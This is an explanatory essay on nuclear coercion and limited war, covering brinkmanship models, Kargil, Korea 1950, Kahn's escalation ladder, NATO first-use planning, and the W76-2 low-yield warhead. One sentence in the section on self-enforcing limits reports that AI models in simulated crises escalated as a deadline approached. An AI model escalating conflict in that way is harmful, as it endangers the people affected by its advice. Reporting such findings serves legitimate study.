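Nuclear risk can also make deterrence harder or easier. To deter a challenge, the defender must be willing to fight, and the challenger must expect to do badly if they fight. Nuclear risk makes fighting worse for both, so it makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. Suppose each side loses 10 per unit of time while fighting and would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange, with n and α as before. Schram's formulas then give the chance of winning that a defender needs to deter a challenge.

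| Value of the prize to each side | Without nuclear risk | With nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 73% |
| 8 | 80% | 53% |

When the prize is worth 4, any defender willing to fight will deter the challenger, but nuclear risk means the defender needs better odds before it is willing. When the prize is worth 8, the defender would fight even with a weaker force, and the added risk helps deter the challenger.

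Overall, Schram found that nuclear risk makes wars rarer. If war does come, a defender may respond to the risk by using more force, to finish quickly. One of his examples is the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956. About 30,000 Soviet troops entered the country, encircled Budapest and defeated the revolutionaries in eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans had possibly not had time to intervene. Schram's other example is India's decision in 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. India sent in at least 40,000 additional soldiers and police, and Pakistan did not fight.

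These cases fit the model but give it little support. As Schram acknowledges, governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly, and he had no record of what India's leaders discussed. The model leaves out the possibility that a larger opening attack is more likely to provoke a nuclear response. It also lets only the defender arm, and Schram notes that some of his results would not hold if the challenger could arm too.

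The risk of demonstrative force depends largely on whether danger comes mainly from the size of an attack or from the length of the fighting. A single small raid looks fairly safe either way if the fighting ends there. If B refuses to concede, Powell's model supports keeping the force small, while Schram's implies that a long series of small strikes could be more dangerous than one decisive campaign.

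The two models also differ in how a defender can show resolve. In Powell's model, a defender loses nothing by manipulating nuclear risk unless war breaks out, so bluffers can do it too, and a resolute defender must sometimes fight to prove its resolve. In a version of Schram's model where only the defender knows its resolve, a resolute defender can instead buy more forces than a bluffer would be willing to pay for, which deters the challenger without a fight.

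### Limited victories over nuclear powers

A nuclear power might also coerce another by inflicting a small conventional defeat while keeping the nuclear risk low. The loser could reverse the defeat only by widening the war, and it would then be the one raising the risk. *Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that this works under two conditions:

1. The challenger has a conventional operation that can succeed while staying within limits on its area, its targets, the size and type of its forces, and its duration.
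2. The challenger's nuclear forces could survive a first strike well enough to retaliate, so that the target cannot credibly threaten to answer a small defeat with nuclear weapons.

The first condition is hard to meet because the limits that make an operation safer also make it more likely to fail. A target can make it harder by dispersing its nuclear weapons and letting lower-level commanders decide whether to use them. The challenger must then limit the operation further to avoid hitting those weapons or provoking their use.

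The article identifies 13 demands that one nuclear power made of another and backed at least partly with the threat of a limited conventional success. Five worked, and both conditions were present in all five.

The Kargil War of 1999 is the clearest case. Pakistani troops had occupied mountain posts on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and could overlook a road that supplied Indian forces. India decided to retake the posts without crossing the line. It used only infantry at first, and when it approved air strikes on 25 May, it barred its aircraft from crossing. Indian troops retook key ground on Tololing Ridge by 20 June and Tiger Hill, another important peak, on 4 July. Pakistan announced its withdrawal the same day, after its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to seek help in ending the conflict. Analysts estimate that each country had eight nuclear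 warheads, and Pakistan could not have been confident of destroying India's in a first strike.

India's limits on the war were hardest to keep while it was losing. V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, later described the setbacks of late May as the closest India came to enlarging the area of conflict. If the assaults on Tololing had kept failing, India might have had to accept the loss or cross the Line of Control.

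After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, India mobilized again. Its demands included that Pakistan hand over 20 criminals and stop militants from entering Kashmir. *Threading the Needle* classifies this as a failure, because India had no limited operation that could have forced Pakistan to choose between conceding and escalating. The conventional and nuclear balances had changed little since 1999, so neither explains well why the outcome was different.

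However, India's demands had changed. In 1999 it wanted troops to leave particular mountains, and its army was already removing them by brute force. In 2001 it wanted Pakistan to change a policy, which no battle could have done directly. The judgments may also be partly circular, since it is easier to call an operation effective when the crisis ended well for the side that carried it out. The pattern rests on only 13 demands, two of them from the unfinished war in Ukraine, so judging a few of them differently could change it.

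### Whether leaders can judge the risk

A leader who wanted to apply v/(v + D) would need to estimate r, with little historical evidence to base it on. The 13 demands came from ten confrontations, none of which had led to nuclear use when the article appeared. Even if each had carried a 7 percent risk, there would have been a 48 percent chance that all ten would end without nuclear use. The record is therefore too short to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 7 percent risk, although an A that values the prize at 5 should accept the first and refuse the second. If an A that values the prize at 10 thinks the risk is 5 percent, it expects to gain 5 by holding on, but if the true risk is 15 percent, it loses 5 on average.

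In *International Security* (winter 2022–23), Pauly and McDermott raised the more basic objection that an accident does not usually start a nuclear war by itself, because a leader still has to decide how to respond. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not control these events, but they could still choose what to do next. If B were certain that both leaders would always choose calmly, such accidents would give it little reason to yield.

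Pauly and McDermott attribute the missing danger to human psychology. They argue that risk comes from accidents, a leader's limited self-control, and a leader's limited control over other people. Anger, humiliation or a wish for revenge may lead someone to escalate after an accident when a calm person would not. They also expect emotions to produce tipping points, where little changes until one event causes a sudden jump. A leader who thinks each additional strike adds 1 percent to the risk may therefore badly misjudge the next one.

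This undermines brinkmanship less than it does the idea that leaders can raise risk in small, measured amounts. Powell's definition of resolve applies whatever the source of the danger, including an opponent's temper. Leaders can also act on rough comparisons, such as the judgment that an invasion is more dangerous than a blockade. But even these can be unreliable. Powell and Schram disagree about whether sending more troops raises or lowers the risk, and no crisis has settled the question.

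Pauly and McDermott analyse how individual leaders decide but do not model how each side responds to the other, so their account cannot predict who will yield or at what level of risk. Coercion depends partly on B believing that A will stop once B complies. An unpredictable temper may also weaken that belief, if B fears that A's leader could lash out after an insult.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article, the political scientist Joshua Rovner raised the possibility that threats of this kind neither give a state leverage nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle but thought the net effect was still unclear. Janice Gross Stein pointed out that the United States had answered Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine by warning of a severe conventional response if Russia used a tactical nuclear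 weapon. By making its response explicit, the United States was trying to leave less to chance.

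## What keeps a war limited, and when limits fail

Enemies seldom negotiate openly over which weapons they will use or which places they will spare. A side may even think that discussing limits would put it at a disadvantage. Schelling suggested that Soviet leaders might refuse to discuss how to limit a nuclear war because the Americans were less willing to start one that might be unlimited. Most limits therefore have to emerge during the fighting, as each side watches what the other does and does not do. Schelling called this tacit bargaining and tried to explain how it could lead two enemies to the same limit.

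### Choosing the same line without talking

Schelling tried several games on small, informal samples of people. In one, two players command opposing armies on a map with roads and a single river. Each wants as much land as possible but wants to avoid a battle. Without communicating, each player orders troops to a line, and they avoid a battle only if the two lines match. Twenty-eight players drew the line along the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

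The river is a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to choose it. The split may be unfair, but the player who gets the poorer bank accepts it because neither player can propose anything else.

A proposal from one side can become a focal point too. In another game, two players won prizes only if they picked the same letter. One proposed R, which would win him the largest prize, and the referee cut off communication before the other could answer. With no other letter to agree on, five of the eight people who played the proposer chose R, as did eight of the nine who played the other side.

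Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to be conspicuous and differ in kind from the alternatives. An army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe that it will make a stand there. If it retreats a mile beyond the river, the enemy has no reason to think it won't retreat another mile. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Both could recognize a rule of "no gas", while "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. Both sides might have preferred to allow gas only in defence, but they could hardly have arrived at that rule without talking.

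Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. He argued that "no nuclear weapons" is an obvious place to stop because each side already expects the other to recognize the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. No particular yield or target offers such a limit, since nuclear weapons vary continuously in size and use. By the late 1950s, the smallest ones resembled heavy artillery in their effects, and some strategists argued that armies should treat them as just another weapon. Schelling accepted the physical comparison but thought the limit depended on shared expectations.

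Schelling's games show that people who want to agree can often do so without speaking, but not that an army will respect a focal point when it sees an advantage in crossing it. *War's Logic*, a history of American strategic thought, adds in its chapter *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* (2021) that one side can break a tacit agreement without warning, and that there may never have been an agreement at all.

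### The line that failed in Korea

The Korean War illustrates both the power and the weakness of conspicuous limits. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By the end of September, American-led UN forces had driven the North's army back towards the 38th parallel, the pre-war boundary, and had to decide whether to cross it.

China warned the Americans not to cross the 38th parallel. On 1 October its foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, said in a speech that China would not "stand idle" if imperialists invaded its neighbour, as the China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported the next day. On 3 October he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that China would "take charge" if American troops crossed, but did not say how. Panikkar objected that the Americans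 might cross within 12 hours, while his government needed 18 to receive his message and act on it. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

The warning had become more definite by the time it reached American embassies. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told them that China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Zhou had proposed the kind of limit that Schelling recommends, based on a famous line on the map and a distinction between nationalities. The Americans crossed anyway, and Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, describes how President Truman ordered General MacArthur north to unify the country and how a Chinese offensive in November drove the UN forces back into South Korea.

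*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses archival records to trace how American officials assessed the danger of Chinese intervention. Between early July and late August, reports for the National Security Council went from barely mentioning it to calling it a "strong" possibility. A few State Department officials took the October warnings at face value. But the CIA and most senior officials judged China's interests by their own reasoning, so they expected China to increase its covert help and stay out of the war itself.

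Many in the State Department distrusted Panikkar, who carried China's warning, and according to DVIDS, the American military's media service, he had reported on 25 September that China would probably not intervene. But the Americans had other evidence. According to a telegram in the State Department (1950) files, the Dutch representative in Peking had also reported that China was considering armed intervention if American troops crossed.

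The US Army's history of the war, reproduced on Korean War Online, shows how officers explained away such evidence. MacArthur's intelligence staff thought it "incredible" that China could fear an American attack on Manchuria, the Chinese region across the Yalu River from North Korea. When Chinese units first appeared south of the river, General Collins, the Army's chief of staff, thought China might have sent a small force as a gesture to save face after Zhou's warnings.

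A focal point can help two sides find a limit only when both see a need for one. The players who settled on the letter R knew that they would lose if their choices differed. In October 1950, however, most American officials thought they could ignore China's line without serious consequences. They also had a second conspicuous line in mind, the Yalu, and assumed that China would be content if they stopped there.

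### The lines that held

Once China was fighting openly, both sides kept to a different set of limits. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces Schelling's list from *Arms and Influence*. The Americans did not bomb across the Yalu or use nuclear weapons. Their enemies did not bomb South Korea, including the vital port of Pusan, or attack American bases in Japan, and they fired on American ships only from the shore. These safe areas became known as sanctuaries. The fighting ended in July 1953 with the armies near the parallel where it had begun.

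Almost all of these limits were simple and qualitative, as Schelling's theory predicts. At least one also put the side observing it at a military disadvantage. In February 1951 MacArthur argued that his forces could not safely attempt major operations in North Korea unless he could strike bases in Manchuria, which he had no authority to do. Leaving such targets alone against the commander's wishes clearly shows restraint.

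China's restraint is harder to interpret. It may have spared Pusan because its aircraft would have had trouble getting there, in which case the Americans were seeing weakness rather than China's half of a bargain. Washington also had its own reasons to avoid a wider war, such as fear of fighting the Soviet Union. Two sides can observe matching limits for separate reasons, and those limits may disappear as soon as one side's reasons change.

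### When a limit enforces itself

Whatever its origin, a limit that no court enforces will last only while both sides expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. Suppose that A and B fight over a series of periods, and that if A breaks the limit once, B stops observing it for good. A gains something at the time of the breach, such as the surprise destruction of an airfield. In every later period it loses L, the difference between fighting with the limit and fighting without it. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that A gives to each period compared with the one before. It is low if A's leaders are impatient or doubt that they will still be in power. The later losses are then worth

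dL + d²L + d³L + … = dL/(1 − d).

A keeps to the limit if its one-time gain is no greater than this sum. For the limit to hold, the same must be true of B, whose gains and losses may be quite different. If L is 2, the sum is 18 when d is 0.9 but only 2 when d is 0.5, so a breach worth 5 would tempt only the less patient government.

L depends on what would replace the limit. Schelling thought that belligerents may respect a rule, even while losing, because they cannot be sure of finding another in time. If there is an obvious fallback limit, breaking the first one does less harm and is therefore more tempting. With d at 0.9, for example, cutting L from 2 to 1 lowers the bound from 18 to 9.

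The bound also falls if both sides know when the war will end, because the penalty then lasts for fewer periods.

| Periods left after the breach | Largest gain the limit can withstand (L = 2, d = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 11.7 |
| No fixed end | 18 |

If a breach is worth 5 to A, the limit fails when three periods remain. With four remaining, the limit looks safe because keeping it is worth 6.2. But if both sides can see that it will fail in the next period anyway, A gains nothing by waiting, so it breaks the limit now. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the beginning. Governments rarely know when a war will end, which helps limits survive. A fixed deadline, such as the start of peace talks or the arrival of an ally, removes some of that protection. In some simulated crises, AI models also escalated as a deadline approached.

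A long record of restraint does not show that the condition still holds, because the gain, L and d can all change during a war. Iran and the United States had observed limits that collapsed in 2026.

### Kahn's ladder

The formula describes a single limit, but a war can have many. Herman Kahn, an American strategist, arranged the possibilities as a ladder in *On Escalation* (1965). Six thresholds divided its 44 rungs into seven groups, which ran from manoeuvres short of a crisis, through "bizarre crises" involving a few nuclear weapons, to all-out attacks on cities. On the top rung, which Kahn called spasm or insensate war, each side fires everything it has.

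Much of Kahn's ladder is nuclear. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman, who counted almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use on rung 15. An early review in The New York Review of Books puts the first nuclear use on rung 21 instead. Both readings fit Kahn's scheme, because rung 15 covers a marginal or ambiguous use that he called "barely nuclear war", while deliberate local use starts at rung 21.

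Kahn wanted to show that a government could stop on any rung of the escalation ladder. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes that he offered the ladder as an aid to thinking about crises and warned against treating it as a rigid template. As an aid, planners can use it to remember that they have options between surrender and catastrophe. It is less useful for predicting how an enemy will interpret the option they choose.

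Rob Tow, in a personal essay on rereading Kahn, objects that Kahn's escalation ladder assumes both sides interpret each other's signals in the same way, and he thinks this assumption now fails (Tow 2026, *What Kahn Got Wrong*). Suppose A considers an attack on a power grid less serious than the sinking of a patrol boat, while B considers it more serious. B sinks one of A's patrol boats. A responds by blacking out one of B's cities for a night, which it intends as a step down the ladder. B sees it as a step up and sinks a frigate. Each government now believes that it has shown restraint and that the other has escalated. Something similar happened in Korea in October 1950, when the Americans saw crossing the 38th parallel as finishing a war they were already in, while China saw it as a new threat to itself.

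If Schelling is right that enemies can recognize only differences in kind, they will have trouble telling apart most of the thirty nuclear options on Kahn's upper rungs in the middle of a war. A planner may know that a strike belongs on rung 25 and not on rung 27, but the people under attack know only that nuclear weapons are exploding and have to guess which rung the attacker intended.

### How limits fail

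A government may break a limit on purpose because it is losing under the existing rules. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that a side is especially likely to escalate when it is at a disadvantage at the current level of fighting or fears for its existence. The condition for a self-enforcing limit helps explain this. A government that expects to fall within a month puts little weight on later periods, so it loses little if the war becomes worse for everyone after that. A side that is winning can therefore drive its opponent to break limits that the winning side relies on.

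Stalemate can also put a war's limits at risk. *Davy Crockett and the Boy Scouts* (2024) argues that decisions about mobilization, the draft and the rotation of soldiers had so weakened the US Eighth Army by late 1952 that it could no longer put military pressure on China and North Korea. With no options left within the existing limits, American leaders publicly proposed going beyond them. A side that wants to keep a war limited may therefore need more conventional strength, so that it can still put pressure on its enemy without escalating.

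Escalation can also be inadvertent, when a government attacks deliberately but does not expect the attack to change the kind of war. The American political scientist Barry Posen gave the best-known account in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He worried that a purely conventional NATO campaign could damage Soviet nuclear forces, or the defences that protected them, as a by-product of ordinary operations. Soviet leaders might then fear that they would soon be unable to retaliate, and the attackers might not notice what they had done. Unlike a losing side that gambles, such attackers would have chosen differently if they had understood the effect.

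In Posen's account, attackers cross a threshold that only their enemy sees. An enemy may set such a threshold around something of no military importance, such as a shrine or a leader's family. A government could address this by declaring its threshold, but it may prefer to stay vague because announcing a threshold can seem to permit everything short of it. Zhou found that a declaration is not enough, because the Americans knew where his threshold was but did not believe that it mattered.

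An accidental breach is an attack that nobody in authority intended, such as when a pilot gets lost or a missile hits the wrong building. The damage it does to the limit depends on how strictly the victim enforces it. In the formula, a single breach ends the limit for good, which gives the strongest possible reason not to cheat. But if there is a 5 percent chance of an accidental breach in each period, and the victim never forgives one, the limit has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 periods. A more forgiving victim makes the limit more likely to survive accidents, but also gives its enemy a chance to disguise a deliberate attack as one.

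Third parties can break limits that both main opponents want to keep. An ally may cross a border on its own, or a neighbour's soldiers may be where nobody expects them. Edward Betts' *escalation ladder*, a web page of excerpts from books, includes a scenario in which China secretly sends special forces into North Korea to restrain it, and an American attack on North Korean artillery unknowingly kills them. China thinks the attack was deliberate and retaliates. Zhou's exemption for South Korean troops in 1950 dealt with part of this problem, because it meant South Korea could not trigger a war with China by crossing the parallel alone.

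### Breaches that both sides hide

Rival governments sometimes preserve a limit by concealing that one of them has broken it. Soviet fighter pilots entered combat over Korea in November 1950 and fought American airmen until the war ended. Moscow kept their involvement secret, and so did Washington, even though American intelligence had detected the pilots. According to Lawfare, the secret lasted until the United States declassified the documents about half a century later.

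The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and a later book, *Secret Wars*, that secrecy among adversaries can help them create limits that last. The book adds cases from the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Shulsky's 2019 review of the book, also titled *Secret Wars*, identifies two ways secrecy does this. Silence denies hawks in both countries a reason to demand victory whatever it takes, which leaves leaders free to settle for less. It also signals to the other government that its rival wants to keep the conflict limited.

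Secrecy reverses the logic of tying hands, because a leader who says nothing about an enemy's pilots can retreat more easily. It also makes a breach less conspicuous. Had Truman announced that Americans and Soviets were shooting at each other, the public would have seen that the two countries had crossed one of the clearest lines of the Cold War. Because the fighting stayed secret, neither government had to treat that limit as abandoned, even though both knew they had crossed it.

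The effect of a secret intervention depends on who detects it. Soviet pilots in the Korean War could signal limited aims to Washington because American intelligence detected them while the American public did not. An intervention that the enemy's government fails to notice, like China's secret move into Korea in 1950, cannot restrain that government.

The American silence is Carson's strongest evidence. An attacker may hide what it is doing for reasons such as surprise or fear of opposition at home, but these do not explain why the victim would keep the attacker's secret. The United States may have had other motives, however, such as protecting the intelligence sources that had identified the pilots. It is also hard to know whether publicity would have widened the war, since neither government tried it. Small Wars Journal (2020) notes in its review that Carson does not claim his theory covers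 every limited war or covert intervention. The theory requires two governments that both want to avoid a larger war and can both keep quiet, and a single leak or defiant announcement by either can make secrecy impossible.

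## Demonstration strikes and limited nuclear options

Schelling thought that "no nuclear weapons" was the most recognizable limit on the means of war. Since the 1960s, American and NATO planners have looked for ways to cross that limit while keeping some of the others. A demonstration strike is a use of force meant to send a signal, with little or no military effect, such as a nuclear explosion over empty sea. A limited nuclear option is a planned use of a few nuclear weapons on selected targets, short of a general attack. Both are forms of coercion, while a nuclear attack meant only to win a battle is brute force. One weapon can serve as both coercion and brute force, since a bomb that stops an armoured division also warns the government that sent the division.

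In *Limited Nuclear War*, Warden (2018) classifies a nuclear explosion over a state's own territory or international waters as a grave threat, but not a nuclear strike, if it does the enemy no physical harm. The enemy might consider it a strike. Kahn's "barely nuclear war" shows how uncertain the first step across the nuclear threshold can be.

### The proposal to demonstrate the first bomb

The idea of a demonstration predates the first nuclear attack. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret American bomb project, sent their government a report on the weapon's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The United States could then say that it had such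 a weapon but had not used it, and offer to give it up under international control. It might still bomb Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The scientists were thus proposing to signal restraint to the world rather than to Tokyo. They doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary bombing would already have burned most of its largest cities. They also thought that if the allies could not agree on international control, an early demonstration would give other countries a faster start in an arms race by showing that the bomb worked. In that case, they believed, the United States would do better to leave them uncertain.

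Officials had already discussed a demonstration aimed at Japan. The physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested one on 31 May, at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, those present rejected the idea over lunch because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners to the site or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its shock value.

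When the Franck Report reached Stimson, he consulted the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and that they had no special competence in political or military problems. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information. But von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, point out that the advisers had changed the demonstration's intended audience. Franck's committee wanted to influence the allies and prevent an arms race, but its critics objected that a demonstration would not make Japan surrender.

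Stimson (1947) defended the decision in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. The test in New Mexico had used a stationary bomb, so it could not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode at the right height. He thought nothing would have damaged the effort to obtain a surrender more than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud. The United States also had only two bombs ready in early August, and a demonstration would have used one. Stimson was answering critics after the event, but the fear of a dud had already come up in the discussion of 31 May.

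A successful explosion might not have persuaded anyone either. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night burst over the middle of Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across. It could have spared the shore, but the light would have peaked after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of its peak by about 8 seconds. Few officials would have seen it, and they would have had no damage to inspect. A bomb on the forested mountains within 50 kilometres of the city would have felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres wide. Von Hippel and Yoshida think this might have done as much to end the war as destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, both at least 700 kilometres from Tokyo. Even after Hiroshima, Japan's military leaders reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion could have come from a conventional bomb.

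Japan's surrender doesn't settle the question, because people disagree about what caused it. Stimson thought the bomb was the controlling factor, while many historians give more weight to the Soviet attack on Manchuria. After months of fire raids, Japan's leaders had little reason to doubt that the United States would destroy cities. They could doubt that it had a new kind of bomb, or many of them, and a demonstration might have eased the first doubt. By the 1960s, Soviet leaders knew that American bombs worked, but they might doubt that an American president would use them to defend West Germany.

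### NATO's first step

NATO in the 1950s relied on "massive retaliation", the threat of large nuclear strikes on the battlefield and on the Soviet Union. According to Warden, American strategists came to regard this as foolhardy once Soviet weapons could reach the United States. Its replacement, flexible response, required forces suited to every kind of attack. NATO's 1968 strategy document lists aggression "ranging from covert operations to all-out nuclear war". The allies still had to decide what their first use of nuclear weapons should look like.

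European governments pressed for early guidelines, while Washington wanted careful study first, according to a declassified American memorandum held by the National Security Archive. In December 1969 NATO's defence ministers adopted two documents, one on consultation and one on the defensive tactical use of nuclear weapons, as a British minister confirmed in UK Parliament's *NATO forces and nuclear weapons*. According to Fakti's *A declassified NATO document from 1969* (2025), which relies on the Russian state news agency TASS, the main purpose of a first nuclear strike under the second document was to make the enemy stop its attack by showing that NATO was determined to escalate. The options included demonstrative use, strikes on the battlefield if conventional forces were failing, and strikes beyond the combat zone. The drafters also wanted the enemy to believe that NATO would keep escalating.

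In *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, Kamp (2025) explains why the allies found it so hard to agree. Most American officers wanted to use nuclear weapons to change the battle, while most Europeans wanted to use them to change the attacker's estimate of the risk. They also disagreed about targets. The United States preferred to strike in Europe and hoped to spare Soviet territory for as long as possible to avoid direct retaliation. The Europeans favoured strikes on the Soviet Union because they feared that the superpowers would otherwise fight a nuclear war in Europe and emerge largely unharmed. Sparing Soviet territory might have reassured Moscow, but it alarmed the allies whom the strike was supposed to protect.

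If the Soviet army kept advancing after the first strike, NATO would need to decide on a second. In May 1972, ministers were still discussing studies of tactical nuclear use (NATO, 1972), and the allies did not agree on general guidelines for follow-up strikes until 1986. The guidelines leaned towards the European idea of a political signal. Henry Kissinger had meanwhile complained that the United States had 7,000 tactical nuclear weapons in Europe and "no rational doctrine for their use" (quoted in Schmid, *Nukleares Skalpell oder Damoklesschwert?*). Some American strategists never accepted the signalling approach. A 1988 report commissioned by the Pentagon recommended threatening nuclear use mainly to deny invading forces success, and not as a link to a wider war (quoted in Binnendijk, *NATO's nuclear challenges*).

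Kamp thinks a nuclear strike by NATO should serve a political purpose, but he warns that an explosion over an uninhabited area could look like a lack of determination. The theory of costly signals supports this warning, because a bluffing state with thousands of warheads could easily detonate one over an empty stretch of the Baltic Sea if it expected no reply.

### From Schlesinger's doctrine to the W76-2

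American leaders wanted similar choices for their own strategic forces, whose plans consisted mostly of very large attacks. In January 1974, President Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, promoted in public. Planners were to prepare limited options and hold back from some targets the enemy valued, so that the enemy would still have something to lose. If war came, the aim was to end it early and at the lowest possible level of violence. The intended message combined resolve with restraint: the United States could answer a limited attack without bringing about its own destruction, and it would spare much of the Soviet Union if Soviet leaders stopped.

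Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which President Carter signed in July 1980, gave more weight to attacks on Soviet military forces, political leaders and command posts. Officials called the policy behind it the "countervailing strategy". They wanted Soviet leaders to see that they could not win a nuclear war of any size or length, even by their own standards. Threatening those leaders may deter them from starting a war, but carrying out the threat could kill the only people able to end it.

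Both directives called for more flexibility than the armed forces delivered. Colby, in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, attributes the shortfall to bureaucratic inertia, changes of leadership, fears of instability and, perhaps above all, the practical difficulty of preparing for a limited nuclear war. At the end of the Cold War, the American arsenal was still best suited to a massive strike.

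The W76-2, a low-yield warhead for the Trident missiles on American submarines, is a more recent attempt to fill the gap. Outside experts estimate its yield at 5 to 8 kilotons, compared with about 90 for the standard version. The Trump administration ordered it in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, and the Navy had deployed it by early 2020. The review raised the concern that Russia might use one small nuclear weapon in a regional war, expecting the United States to have no reply except a far larger one. By fielding the warhead, the administration hoped to signal to Russian leaders in peacetime that this expectation was wrong.

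### Four premises and their weak points

Colby wrote his defence of limited options about a decade before he became the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in 2025. His case rests on four premises.

1. An enemy will not believe that the United States would start a general nuclear war, and invite its own destruction, over an ally or a regional dispute.
2. The enemy may believe that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons, because such a strike would not be plainly suicidal.
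3. The enemy can recognize the limit from the number, power, location and targets of the weapons, and from what Washington says about them.
4. An enemy that still has much to lose has good reason to stop, or at least to reply on a similar scale.

Colby's main purpose is to prevent a war, since an enemy that accepts these premises will be more cautious about starting one.

Colby cites the political scientist Kenneth Waltz as holding the contrary view, that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation deters. Colby grants that the chance of an irrational American attack would induce some caution, but he expects a usable force to induce more. An enemy may doubt that Americans would invite nuclear strikes on their own cities over a Baltic state or Taiwan. Waltz's side can answer this doubt better with the theory of brinkmanship than with irrationality, because the enemy needs only to fear that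 a war will slip out of control. Limited options therefore add most to deterrence where that fear is weakest.

The second premise holds only if a small strike is unlikely to lead to a large war. In the earlier brinkmanship example, the more resolute government would accept at most a 10 percent risk of disaster. If the president thinks one low-yield strike carries a 20 percent risk of general war, the threat of that strike is hardly more believable than the threat of general war. A less powerful warhead reduces the immediate damage but doesn't by itself bring the risk below 10 percent.

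Critics also fear that usable weapons will tempt leaders to use them. Colby replies that having an option does not oblige a president to choose it, and that some conventional attacks could be more dangerous. He writes that during the 1973 war, as Syrian forces advanced, Israeli leaders considered both using nuclear weapons and attacking Soviet aircraft that were supplying the Arab armies. He thinks that if the war had gone worse for Israel, a single demonstrative nuclear explosion might have been less escalatory than attacking the Soviet planes. But this compares the demonstration with an exceptionally reckless alternative, and Colby himself calls avoiding all nuclear use the clearest barrier against catastrophe.

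Critics of the W76-2 have concentrated on the third premise. Radars and satellites can detect a missile but not the intention behind it, and a Trident with one small warhead looks the same in flight as a Trident with several large ones. Suppose a government sees one missile approaching and must decide whether to retaliate at once. Immediate retaliation means all-out war and a loss of 100. If the government waits and the strike turns out to be limited, it loses 10. If it waits and the missile is the start of an attempt to destroy the government's weapons, the loss depends on how many survive.

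| The government's nuclear forces | Loss if it waits and the attack is a disarming one | It should wait if it puts the chance of a disarming attack below |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly survive | 120 | 82% |
| Mostly destroyed | 300 | 31% |

The usual reply to the warning problem is that no sensible government would launch its whole arsenal because of one missile. That reply is fairly strong for Russia, whose forces are large and survivable, and weaker for a country that fears losing a small arsenal. The danger may also start before any launch. In a 1986 newsletter, the Federation of American Scientists warned that the Soviet Union might overreact to NATO's nuclear preparations and strike first.

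Recognizing a limit also requires working communications. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in 1981 that command systems were so fragile that leaders would probably lose control early in a nuclear exchange. Colby would therefore spare the enemy's leaders, strategic weapons and strategic command posts, confine the first strikes to military targets inside the existing war zone, and tell the enemy at once what terms would end the attack. Yet his list of logical targets in a hypothetical war with China includes regional command centres. Chinese leaders who had just lost contact with a regional headquarters might not know whether their national command was next.

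Unequal stakes weaken the fourth premise. The United States would probably be defending an ally far from home, while its enemy might be fighting for territory it regards as its own, or for the survival of its government. Colby accepts that the side with more at stake has the advantage in a straight contest of resolve. He wants the United States to compensate with "escalation advantage", meaning that each further step would improve the American position more than the enemy's. He thought this feasible against China but expected less of it against Russia, whose arsenal matches the American one. At the time, he said China appeared to be avoiding a large nuclear build-up. The Pentagon estimates that China has since expanded its arsenal to more than 600 warheads, which makes the advantage harder to obtain.

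Bradford Clark of the National Defense University suggested a different remedy at a symposium introduced by David Trachtenberg (*Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, 2023). Clark pointed out that a weak state at war with the United States may soon think its survival is at stake, however small the original dispute. Washington can reduce this danger by limiting its aims and, above all, by not seeking to overthrow the enemy's government. Clark conceded that this would be hardest in a war over Taiwan, because the Chinese Communist Party might see any defeat as a threat to its rule.

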